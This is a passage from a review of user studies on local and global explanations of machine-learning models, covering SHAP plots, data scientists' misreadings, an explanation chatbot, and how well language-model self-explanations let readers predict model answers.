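No group saw only local scores, so the experiment can't show that adding global scores to them helped. Global scores did not help on their own, which suggests that most of the combination's benefit came from the local scores. But people saw the local scores for the same images whose labels they had to predict, and those scores partly gave the answer away. When the network gives "zebra" a low probability, the concepts have little probability to explain, so their scores tend to be near zero. For an image of a cross between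 a zebra and a donkey, all the scores were zero and the network's answer was "not zebra". Some participants wondered whether they could take zeros to mean "not zebra". The third group's 82% therefore shows that people can infer a prediction from its explanation, but not that they could predict the network's output for an unexplained image.

Schrouff and colleagues point out that their test may have put global explanations at a disadvantage, because each question was about a single image and many images were borderline cases. Some participants said they gave more weight to a local score if the concept was important globally, so the global scores may have helped them interpret the local ones.

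*Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) compared people who saw only local explanations, only global ones, or both. The system recommends research papers using a linear model with a weight for each of 15,000 terms. The global explanation lists the 80 terms most related to the user's feed, and the local one gives two to four terms behind a particular recommendation. In a first study with 30 computer scientists, those who had both kinds felt better able to explain how the system should change than those who had either kind alone, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Having both had no detectable effect on how well people felt they could predict future recommendations.

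In a second study, 30 other computer scientists had to spot irrelevant papers in a feed and rank three new papers as the system would, which is a small test of forward simulation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions, and the earlier difference in confidence did not reappear. On one of the two feeds, people with both explanations took longer to spot the irrelevant papers than people with only one. With groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, and participants could often judge a paper from its title anyway. Radensky and colleagues also cite an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which people who saw both kinds of explanation were best at evaluating agents trained by reinforcement learning, so the combination may help in other settings.

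People can also like a longer explanation without learning more from it. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) trained small decision trees to predict coronary heart disease. Their local explanation states in words the rule that applied to a patient, for example that the risk is high because the patient has an unhealthy body mass index and drinks more than a certain amount. Their global explanation lists every rule that leads to a prediction of high risk and then identifies the one the patient meets, so it contains the local explanation.

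The analysis covers 49 people recruited online. Each person saw both kinds of explanation for a smaller and a larger tree, and also a list of features with positive SHAP values. After each explanation, they selected the features they thought had influenced the model. They also rated whether they understood how the model would behave for another patient and whether the explanation was too long.

| Explanation | Felt understanding of another patient's case (0 to 1) | Too long (0 to 1) | Features wrongly selected or left out |
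|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.66 | 0.16 | 12% |
| Local, smaller tree | 0.71 | 0.26 | 7% |
| Local, larger tree | 0.67 | 0.23 | 13% |
| Global, smaller tree | 0.72 | 0.56 | 19% |
| Global, larger tree | 0.74 | 0.52 | 30% |

The explanation that participants rated highest for understanding also led to the most errors, although the ratings did not differ significantly. Sivaprasad and colleagues grouped the participants by their answers. Eleven preferred local explanations and understood them well. Sixteen strongly preferred global ones but criticised the wording, and the other 22 also rated global explanations highest, but by a smaller margin. Many participants preferred the longer explanations even though they did not fully understand them.

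The error rates exaggerate the disadvantage of global explanations, because the scoring was stricter for them. Selecting only the features in the patient's own rule earned full marks after a local explanation but lost marks after a global one, where the correct answer was every feature in the tree. Wording caused errors with both kinds of explanation. For instance, when the risk was described as high "even if" the patient was not a heavy smoker, about half or more of the participants left out the feature that followed "even if", although the tree had checked it. The study did not ask participants to predict the model's output for another patient, so it did not test the ability they rated.

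Global explanations seem to help people predict a model's output when they give the whole rule in a usable form. In the French loan experiment by John-Mathews, people with a complete points table predicted the algorithm's decisions better than people with SHAP values, though the table belonged to a simpler model. The global scores for the zebra network showed which concepts mattered on average but not how to combine them to predict the network's output.

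### Effects on people's own decisions

A loan officer who uses a model's advice has to make a good decision, which may not require predicting the model's output. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people accept or reject eight loan requests. Some had no help, some saw a random forest's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and the others also saw an explanation: similar cases, SHAP values, an anchor or counterfactuals. The forest was 83% accurate on test data, but the researchers deliberately included three requests that it got wrong.

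SHAP values did not make decisions more accurate than the other kinds of help did. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, mainly by leading people to follow the model when it was right, even though participants found them harder to understand. Asking participants only which explanation was clearest would have missed this benefit.

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), by the same researchers, reanalyses data from 242 people in this loan study and in another about screening job applicants. It compares SHAP values with what the researchers call "model-centric" explanations. In the job-applicant study these summarised the model's general behaviour, but in the loan study they were anchors, which are local explanations. The pooled results therefore do not compare local explanations with global ones.

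When the model's advice was right, people with SHAP values made more correct decisions than people with model-centric explanations. According to the fitted regression, they decided correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 49%, when the model's confidence was low, and 81% of the time, compared with 73%, when it was high. But when the advice is right, deciding correctly is the same as following it, so SHAP values may simply have made the model more persuasive. That would be harmful whenever the model was wrong.

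Cau and Spano's analysis of wrong advice covered only the 133 decisions in which the model had also expressed low confidence. They divided people by *need for cognition*, the personality trait of enjoying effortful thinking. People low in this trait copied the wrong advice less often with SHAP values than with model-centric explanations, while people high in it copied the advice more often with SHAP values. Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking may use an explanation to find reasons to believe a wrong prediction.

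This is a weak basis for matching explanations to personalities. The difference between the two groups only just reached significance (p = 0.041). The article reports that copying fell from 28% to 11% and rose from 17% to 24%, but its regression table implies a fall from 81% to 62% and a rise from 67% to 80% for the job task. Both sets of figures show changes in the same directions, but the size of the effect is unclear. The original loan study found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in need for cognition.

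### Why studies of global explanations disagree

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) tries to resolve such conflicts by sorting studies according to who the users were, what data they had and what they were trying to find out. Adding global explanations improved understanding, raised trust or kept people from trusting the model too much in some studies, but added work without improving performance in others.

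Ziadeh and Knoche link the disagreement to the task. The favourable studies gave people a table of data and asked them to assess predictions about the future, such as whether an offender would commit another crime. The unfavourable ones used material such as text, which people could check by reading. This makes sense, because a teacher can see whether a highlighted sentence contains an error, but nobody can tell from a defendant's age how much it ought to add to a risk score. Someone assessing a risk score therefore has more reason to want to know how the model works in general.

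The pattern rests on only four studies, and the survey is inconsistent about two of them. Elsewhere it cites one of the favourable studies as finding that global information had no effect, and its own table classifies one of the unfavourable studies as using structured data. Other experiments fit the pattern only in part. Global scores did not help with the zebra images, which fits. But the heart disease trees also predict the future from a table, and people who saw global explanations of them made more errors about the model's features and did not feel that they understood it significantly better. The kind of global explanation could matter as much as the task, since a ranking of features, a list of rules and a description of the training data give people different information.

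### Stating what an explanation leaves open

People often read more into an explanation than it contains. An obvious remedy is to warn them that the explanation applies to one patient and doesn't show that glucose is the most important factor for everyone. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, doubt that warnings are enough. An explanation leaves out so much that a complete list of its omissions would overwhelm the reader. People also have to understand a warning to act on it, and even then they learn only what they cannot conclude from the explanation.

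They propose adding a second explanation to correct the mistake that the first is likely to cause. Suppose an attribution shows cholesterol as the largest contributor to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack. The patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol is enough to change the prediction. A counterfactual might show that slightly lower blood pressure and more frequent exercise would change it instead. The attribution in turn corrects the impression that blood pressure and exercise contributed most to the original prediction. The two explanations can also be more informative together than either alone, as they were for model A.

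To choose a pair, Xuan and colleagues define H(X) as the amount of intelligible information in explanation X, and I(X; Y) as the information that X and Y share. The gain from adding Y to X is then

H(Y) − I(X; Y)

The gain should be large, but the overlap should not be zero, because readers need something in common to connect the two explanations. The paper therefore advises against pairing a counterfactual with a global ranking of features. It suggests approximating H by measures such as an explanation's length or number of features but gives no formula, so these definitions are more useful for design than for measurement. The paper reports no experiment.

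A later study suggests that a second explanation is not enough by itself. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. For one applicant, they showed SHAP values, a counterfactual and *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curves, which plot how the prediction for that applicant changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. All nine people inferred from the size or shape of the curves which features had mattered most to the current score, and assumed that the trends would hold for other applicants, though the curves support neither conclusion.

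Showing all three explanations side by side did not reliably correct these mistakes. People tended to rely on the explanation they found most intuitive, and either used the others to confirm what they already believed or ignored them. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did little better, because it never told people why the first explanation could not answer their question. One person who saw the global ranking of features after the local one found the difference between them "very confusing".

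The researchers therefore built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that takes the explanation on the screen into account. When someone asks a question, a language model compares it with a prepared description of what that explanation can and cannot show. If the explanation contains the answer, the chatbot gives it. If not, the chatbot says why and presents another explanation that does. Ordinary code computes the explanations, so the language model does not have to invent any numbers.

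An online experiment tested the Navigator with 316 people. About half saw SHAP values and the rest saw ICE curves. Within each half, one group had only the explanation and a brief note on what it shows. A second group had a chatbot that stated the explanation's limits but offered no second explanation, and the third group had the full Navigator. The second and third groups had to ask the chatbot at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about explanations for two new applicants, without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

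| Correct responses | Explanation only | Limits stated | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions, SHAP | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Unanswerable questions, ICE | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Answerable questions, SHAP | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Stating the limits raised scores on unanswerable questions by 21 and 18 percentage points, and adding a second explanation raised them by a further 16 and 26. The Navigator also raised scores on answerable questions, by about 13 points for both kinds of explanation. People had therefore not merely become more cautious, which would have lowered those scores. The chatbot was absent during the test, so people must have remembered something about how to read the explanations, at least for a few minutes.

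These effects are among the largest that any remedy has produced, but the conditions favoured the Navigator. Its descriptions included misreadings from the interviews, and the test covered the same kinds of misreading. People with a chatbot also spent about six minutes longer on the study. No group used a chatbot that supplied other explanations without stating the limits of the first, so the only evidence that such a chatbot would not have been enough comes from the nine interviews.

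The test also measured whether people understood the explanation, not whether they could predict the model's output. Some questions were about generalizing from one case to the whole model, such as whether raising a feature would also raise the score for other applicants. A person who answers "cannot tell" avoids a false belief about the model but still doesn't know what it would do. This is progress, since part of understanding the whole model is knowing where an explanation stops holding. To show that people also knew more about the model, Xuan and colleagues would have needed to ask them to predict its output for new applicants without showing them explanations.

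People who learned only what SHAP values leave out understood the values better than people who received no such information, but were less satisfied and rated the values as less detailed. The full Navigator removed this disadvantage, and people found it more useful than the chatbot that only stated limits. Neither chatbot made the explanations seem significantly easier to understand. About 78% of the questions people asked could not be answered from the explanation on the screen, so the limits concerned things people wanted to know.

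### Interaction and text

People without technical training often say they would rather ask questions than look at a fixed chart. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study in which such users wanted to ask their own questions in ordinary language, know whether an explanation was correct, and see explanations for particular groups of cases. It also cites a study of 17 non-experts who understood a recommendation system better after seeing its whole prediction process. Unlike the first study, which concerns preferences, this one is some evidence that a view of the whole system improves understanding.

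In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik combined interaction, text and a global view in one interface for a loan model much like the one in the experiment by Chromik and colleagues. As in that experiment, a table shows individual applicants' SHAP values as coloured cells. Beside it, a box plot for each feature value, such as "self-employed", shows how its SHAP values vary over the dataset. Hovering over a cell or a box shows an explanation in plain words.

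The box plots show how far a local explanation generalises. A narrow box means a feature value affects most applicants in the same way, so what a person learns from one case probably holds for others. A wide box indicates interactions, as vertical spread does in a dependence plot. An orange circle marks any SHAP value far outside the usual range, as a warning not to generalise from that case. Hovering over the circle highlights the applicant's other unusual features, which may be involved in the interaction.

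Sixteen people with university degrees explored the interface for 10 to 15 minutes and rated their understanding from 1 to 7. They then used the global view to predict the model's output for six applicants, each chosen to have at most two unusual SHAP values. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the text, the interaction or the box plots improved anyone's predictions. Participants liked the text, and one said the graph would have been difficult to understand without it. But several found the interface overwhelming at first, and one who understood the boxes still found it "hard to actually apply this data to the applicants". That person suggested adding a short summary of each loan request and of the global view.

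Six of the 16 participants predicted the model's behavior less accurately than random guessing would, and they could not be identified from their own ratings. Of the 11 who gave themselves at least a 4, meaning they said they understood which features were more important than others, five did worse than guessing. Only one of the five who rated themselves lower did worse than guessing.

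## How data scientists and other professionals use local explanations

Most participants in these experiments had never seen the model and had to judge it from what the researchers showed them. Data scientists can inspect the data, run their own tests and choose their own tools, so one might expect them to do better. Researchers usually study data scientists by watching a small number of them work or interviewing them about their habits.

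### Taking plots at face value

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) asked six data scientists at a large technology company what tends to go wrong in their work, then built those problems into a task based on census data about income. They watched 11 data scientists explore a model with an explanation tool. Five used SHAP, and six used a tool for generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature and so contain no interactions. Both tools show a global ranking of features, a plot for each feature, and explanations of single predictions.

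| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Age changed to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Model trained on data from 1994 | 10 |
| Same type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education included twice, as two features | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Too few cases to show how to improve the model | 8 |

Participants noticed only about two and a half of the six problems on average, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

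The altered ages made the model predict higher incomes at exactly 38. One participant saw this in the plot and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The plot showed the model's behaviour accurately, but the participant did not recognise that behaviour as a fault. Another participant checked SHAP's result for age against a statistical test on the data and concluded, "All's good!" But the test used the same altered data, so it could not have exposed the problem. Several participants said they trusted the tools partly because the tools were popular.

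The last problem in the table is the most relevant to generalising from single predictions. Participants saw local explanations for 20 people whom the model had misclassified and had to suggest ways to improve the model. Eight of the 11 recognised that they could not do this effectively from so few cases, and this was the only question on which average confidence fell below 5. These data scientists were more cautious about a handful of local explanations than about plots that summarised the whole dataset.

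Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning, using the same data and tools. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared the most important. This made people less confident that the model was reasonable but had no detectable effect on whether they thought it was ready to use. Across all groups, about two thirds rated it as ready.

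The survey also asked people to describe what the score axis in each plot represented.

| Description of the score | Local explanation | Plot of one feature | Global ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Someone who only repeated the title may have known more than they wrote, so these figures probably understate how much people understood. But many in the last row misunderstood the score, thinking it was the model's prediction or the person's true label.

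People with more experience in machine learning read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable. These last two correlations are weak (−0.17 and −0.27), though Kaur and colleagues call them strong.

Some of the confusion came from the displays. SHAP's *force plot* lays a prediction's contributions end to end, and a participant trying to compare their lengths asked, "Am I supposed to have some sort of calipers?" Collaris, Liang and Willemsen later compared chart types in two experiments with 546 participants. Bar charts and waterfall plots worked equally well, while force plots seemed to work worse, regardless of people's skills and experience.

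### Two meanings of "importance"

A clearer chart does not help someone who misunderstands what feature importance measures. Dennis Collaris and Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology studied this misunderstanding in 2022 by interviewing data scientists. They describe the results in *Data scientists don't always ask questions persistently enough*, an article in the university magazine Cursor.

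A gradient-based explanation method changes a feature very slightly and measures how much the prediction changes. An ablation-based method removes the feature's value, for instance by replacing a person's age with every other possible age and averaging the change in the prediction. SHAP is closer to an ablation-based method.

Ablation and gradient scores for the same feature can be completely different. Suppose a model outputs 1 for everyone under 30 and 0 for everyone else, and a fifth of the population is under 30. For a 25-year-old, replacing the age with one drawn at random from the population lowers the output by 0.8 on average, so age gets a high ablation score. The gradient for age is zero because being slightly older or younger doesn't change the output. Someone who read 0.8 as a gradient would expect the output to rise as the person got older, but it drops to 0 at age 30.

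Many of the data scientists expected something the methods do not provide, and some thought feature importance combined the two meanings. According to Collaris and Weerts, even some researchers who work on explanation methods believe the two kinds are the same. The article gives no counts, so it does not show how common this mistake is among professionals.

The mistake matters less for linear models, where the ablation score is the slope multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average, so an analyst can easily recover the slope. In a model with thresholds or interactions, the score at one input does not give the slope at that input or any other.

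### Four summaries of the same SHAP values

In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) studied how professionals turn SHAP values into claims about a whole model. They first interviewed ten people who develop machine learning models in fields such as medicine, retail and finance, all of whom had used explanation tools. All ten said, without being asked about it specifically, that they used the ranking of features by mean absolute SHAP value. They used it to get an overall sense of the model, check that the top features were plausible, decide what to investigate, and describe the model to others.

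They knew the ranking had weaknesses. One called it "somewhat arbitrary", and some pointed out that it can hide a rare feature with a large effect. They used it anyway, partly because a short list is easy to communicate. Other interviews suggest that ease of communication is a common concern. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners and found that people in different roles often interpret a model together, comparing their mental models and building trust. *Gamut*, a study of professional data scientists, found that they adapt explanations to their audience and often have to balance simplicity against completeness.

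Okeson and colleagues proposed showing the usual ranking together with three others, all calculated from the same SHAP values:

| Summary of a feature's SHAP values | Calculation | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | average size over all cases | the feature matters on average |
| Range | highest value minus lowest | it matters greatly for at least one case |
| Typical range | 95th percentile minus 5th | it matters for a substantial group |
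| Frequency in the top three | share of cases in which it is among the three largest in size | it often matters more than most other features |

In a model that predicts income from census data, capital gain has a mean absolute value of 0.73, compared with 0.43 for weekly working hours. But capital gain is among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. Capital loss ranks eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people have extreme values.

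The earlier example of a mark on 2% of applicants' records shows why such disagreements are useful. The mark has almost the same mean absolute value as a feature that changes everyone's score slightly. Its range is 0.5, compared with 0.04 for the other feature, but its typical range is zero because the 5th and 95th percentiles both fall among applicants without the mark. A high range with a low typical range is therefore a sign that a feature has a large effect on a small group. However, none of the four summaries can distinguish model A from model B, and neither could the earlier averages.

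### What developers did with the four rankings

Seven of the ten developers took part in the main study, in sessions of about an hour. Four saw the income model and three saw a model of the risk of death. Each began with a notebook containing the usual ranking, a summary plot of every SHAP value, and a dependence plot for each feature. They answered questions about what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-developer, and what they would do next to debug it. They then answered the same questions with a second notebook that added the other three rankings.

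With the first notebook, most participants based their descriptions on a few highly ranked features. With the second, three looked for features that ranked highly on every list, and two of these three described this as "flattening" the rankings back into one. Five looked for disagreements between the rankings. One of the five had initially listed capital gain among the most influential features, but noticed that its position differed between the rankings and concluded that outliers had probably raised its average. Another investigated the frequency ranking and found a group of patients with diastolic blood pressure below 20, values so low that they were probably missing or mistyped.

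Participants also became less sure that they understood the model. One said the new rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals" on how important each feature was. Another was "a little confused" and no longer knew which ranking to trust. The summary and dependence plots in the first notebook already contained the information behind the new rankings, but participants had overlooked the variation in those plots until they saw the new rankings.

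Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this loss of confidence, but they did not measure whether people's claims about the model became more accurate. Some probably did. The participant who reconsidered capital gain had good reason to, since it was a top-three feature for only a fifth of people. The participant who no longer knew which ranking to trust called the four "kind of equivalent", but they measure different things. That person's uncertainty seems to have come at least partly from confusion about the summaries rather than from a better understanding of the model.

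The rankings could also make people more confident. One participant felt surer that age was important because it ranked highly on all the lists. This agreement is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on how the SHAP values are summarized, but any error in those values affects all four rankings, so it is not independent evidence about the model. In the earlier example, employment decides the outcome for everyone under 65 but always has a SHAP value of zero, so its mean absolute value, range and typical range are all zero too.

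Everyone saw the notebooks in the same order, so some participants may have changed their minds because they had more time to think. A better test would have participants write down claims with both sets of rankings, in varying order, and check those claims on new cases, as Zhou and colleagues did with their rules. If the loss of confidence were useful, people would become less sure mainly of the claims that failed.

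Participants' most common worry was time. One developer said it might be easy to skip the extra rankings when "really strapped for time", and that in industry "you frequently are". Okeson and colleagues suggest that practice could reduce the burden, since participants were seeing the rankings for the first time.

### Novices and experts with the same plots

Experienced people do not necessarily examine explanations more thoroughly than novices. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore a model of who survived the Titanic. Participants could use SHAP plots or write their own code, and then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. The novices got 80.9% right, with an average confidence of 5.95 out of 7, while the experts got 74.2% right, with an average confidence of 6.1.

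With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Naqvi and colleagues also classified people mainly by a test of AI knowledge, and all 23 were between 21 and 30 years old, so the experts were not veterans. How the two groups worked is more informative than the difference between them.

The novices studied each plot closely, looked at the plots again before answering, and used them to build stories about the passengers. One suggested that passengers with expensive tickets survived because they had more lifeboats, but the model's predictions cannot show whether that was the reason. Another read the plots as showing that women were more likely to survive, as they were on the Titanic. A third remembered a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive and thought that an individual prediction fitted this pattern. A person can therefore use a single case to confirm a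 general claim that reverses the true pattern.

The experts started with hypotheses about the data and used SHAP mainly to check them. They typically examined one representative plot and skimmed similar ones. Many soon felt they understood enough and stopped consulting some of the plots. This saved time but made them rely on first impressions. They were more sceptical of SHAP than the novices were, though not always for good reasons. When a plot showed what looked like bias or overfitting, several experts blamed SHAP instead of the data or the model. Only two correctly saw that the plots showed a possible fault in the model.

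These experts distrusted the tool because it showed a strange pattern, whereas the participant who saw the spike at age 38 accepted it because it came from the tool. Either reaction can leave a fault in the model undiscovered.

### Legal experts judging explanations for a customer

Lawyers use explanations for other purposes, such as deciding whether a customer could challenge a refusal. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can contest certain fully automated decisions. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) used nine questionnaires and six follow-up interviews to ask legal experts whether current explanations would help them contest such a decision.

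In the questionnaire, the experts acted as a bank's legal adviser. A random forest had refused credit to two customers, wrongly classifying one of them as high-risk. Each expert saw a global SHAP ranking and two of three kinds of local explanation: SHAP values, counterfactuals, and a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for a different outcome.

The experts generally found the global ranking uninformative because it contained nothing about the customer, and they preferred the local explanations. One suspected that the ranking was misleading because moving money from savings to a current account would not improve the chance of getting credit. This expert recognised that a feature's importance does not show what would happen if a customer changed that feature, a point that many lay participants and some data scientists overlook.

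But the experts did not find the local explanations sufficient either. They mostly considered local SHAP values inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair, and one could not see how the counterfactuals helped a customer assess the risk of discrimination. Discrimination usually concerns how a bank treats groups of applicants, and one explained decision is not enough to establish that.

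State and colleagues conclude that combining global and local explanations is better than using either alone. They have little evidence for this, because questionnaire respondents generally preferred local explanations and only two interviewees recommended combining the two, one of whom wanted "global before and local afterwards". The study also relied on the experts to judge how well they understood the explanations, and did not test whether they could use an explanation to build a successful challenge. State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR.

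### How far observations of professionals can be trusted

Watching people at work can reveal what a controlled experiment misses. An experiment that gives everyone the same chart cannot show that all ten developers would have chosen the mean absolute ranking themselves, or would skip a more careful analysis under time pressure. Observation can also expose problems with the sample. Naqvi and colleagues discarded their first group of participants after interviews showed that most knew less than their test scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study.

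These studies are much less useful for estimating how common a mistake is. Four of the 11 data scientists noticed the altered ages, but all 11 were volunteers from one company. Even if they had been a random sample of the profession, the true share who would notice could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 69%. The survey of 197 people gives more precise figures, but its participants were also volunteers and could not explore the data themselves.

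Most of these studies also do not show what caused a mistake. Kaur and colleagues had no control group working without an explanation tool, so participants might have missed just as many problems without one. The rearranged feature names are an exception, because the researchers assigned them at random. That comparison shows implausible explanations reduced confidence in the model, but not enough to change people's views on deploying it.

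### Where professionals make the same mistakes as lay people

Professionals and lay participants made several of the same mistakes. Data scientists overlooked differences in scale between plots, just as participants did in the experiment by Jalali and colleagues. Some data scientists also treated an importance score as if it showed the effect of changing a feature. Many were confident despite missing a great deal, like the lenders who studied SHAP values for loan applicants.

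The comparison is imperfect because several of the controlled experiments also used people with technical training. The people who predicted the image network's outputs and those tested by Jalali and colleagues had such training and still made many wrong predictions. Technical knowledge alone evidently does not enable people to predict a model's outputs from a few local explanations.

Professionals may be better at judging their own understanding, at least of the plots. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, respondents' confidence that they understood the plots correlated at 0.49 with their accuracy in reading them. Schuff and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation between how predictable people felt a classifier was and how well they predicted it. But reading a value from a plot is easier than predicting a new output, so the professionals might have judged themselves less accurately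 on prediction.

Most of the data scientists also realised that 20 explained errors were too few to show how to improve a model. The mostly lay participants in the experiment by Xuan and colleagues usually did not recognise which questions an explanation left unanswered. The two groups answered different questions, so their results are not directly comparable, but professionals may notice missing information more readily when they have to act on an explanation.

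Professionals' clearest advantage is that they can check an explanation against other information. The developer who found the implausible blood pressures recognised the problem from medical knowledge, and the experts studied by Naqvi and colleagues wrote code to test their assumptions. Such checks can correct a mistaken generalisation if they don't repeat the explanation's errors or use the same faulty data.

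## Language models: explaining one answer and explaining the model

Someone who doubts a language model's answer can ask the model for its reasons. The reply is fluent and often contains a general principle, so it seems to explain more than the one answer. Researchers can also trace the computation inside the model that led to the answer. Both the reply and the trace are local explanations. The theorem by Günther and colleagues on large numbers of explanations covers only tabular data, so the evidence on how far these explanations generalise comes from experiments.

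### What people can predict from a model's own explanation

If a language model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested such expectations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* They measured an explanation's *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well it lets someone infer the model's answers to related questions. Researchers call these questions counterfactuals whether or not the answer changes. They found that the inferences were often wrong, and that how plausible an explanation sounded was unrelated to how well it predicted the model's answers.

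An explanation can fail this test even if the answer is correct. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly answers that dolphins swim, explains that all aquatic animals swim, and then answers that starfish don't. The paper also extends the test to longer outputs such as news summaries, where readers can at best use an explanation to predict what a summary will include, not how the model will word it.

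Counterfactual simulatability is a form of forward simulation, but it covers only questions close to the explained one, so even a perfect score would not amount to an understanding of the whole model.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the test to 28 volunteers, university students who mostly used language models frequently but knew little about explanation methods. In each trial, a participant saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. The participant rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were about predicting GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, guessed yes or no, and wrote a sentence or so on how they had decided. In a second phase, participants also saw GPT-4's explanation, either step-by-step reasoning or a justification of its answer.

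The researchers changed each of 50 starting questions in seven ways to make follow-up questions. Three language models each wrote one kind freely, and the other four kinds followed fixed procedures. The table gives the share of correct guesses. Each figure is based on 100 questions, except those in the last row.

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
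| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Assumption reversed ("If sea level were 4,000 metres higher...") | 36% | 40% |
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Quantity changed ("all" to "some") | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct guesses in 700. The gain in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample is too small to detect small effects reliably. People who saw SHAP values for a refused loan had likewise felt better able to predict the algorithm, but their predictions were no better.

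Some of the extra confidence may have come from the instructions. According to the paper's description of the method, the explanations concerned the starting question, but the participants' guidelines described them as explanations of the reasoning for the follow-up. Participants who believed the guidelines had good reason to feel confident. Also, no group repeated the task without explanations, so practice could account for part of both increases.

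The participants' comments suggest that an explanation helps when it contains the fact needed to predict the model's answer to a follow-up question. One participant had to predict whether GPT-4 would say that few students are guaranteed lunch at school, and could tell from the explanation because it mentioned a programme of free and cheap lunches for eligible students. Explanations didn't help when the follow-up changed a condition they had not discussed. For example, an explanation that said a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align" left one participant unsure what would happen once the conditions changed. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant, and led people to abandon a correct guess.

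### Larger gains when language models do the predicting

Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions, and here the explanations seemed to help far more. Accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the human participants had to choose. On follow-up questions written by GPT-4, with its step-by-step reasoning as the explanation, GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted 57% of the questions without explanations and 91% with them. Its overall score rose from 48% to 81%, mostly because it attempted more questions, as its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%.

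Better evidence for a benefit comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested the explanations of 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the cases came from ordinary tables about subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. The second case in each pair was a real record that differed from the first in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second case, once without the explanation of the first and once with it. Mayne and colleagues report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

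(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

This share was between 11% and 37%, depending on which model wrote the explanations, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The same formula gives a share of about 5% for the people in Hong and Roth's study.

The two results are closer than they look, because 700 guesses are too few to rule out a gain of several points. The studies also used different kinds of questions. Every patient in a table has the same few features, so a remark that chest pain outweighs age applies to the next patient, but the answer to a trivia question can depend on a fact the explanation did not mention. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea by comparing their weights. Predicting its answer about a pea and a dollar bill requires knowing what weight it would give for a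 dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues chose neighbouring cases partly to avoid such questions. The benefit they measured also varied, from 43% of the possible gain on a diabetes dataset to 6% on moral dilemmas. They tested no people, so their results do not show that people would learn as much from the same explanations.

Explanations can mislead even when they help on average. For between 5% and 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were exchanged, it chose to swerve, although a reader applying that principle would have predicted that it would continue.

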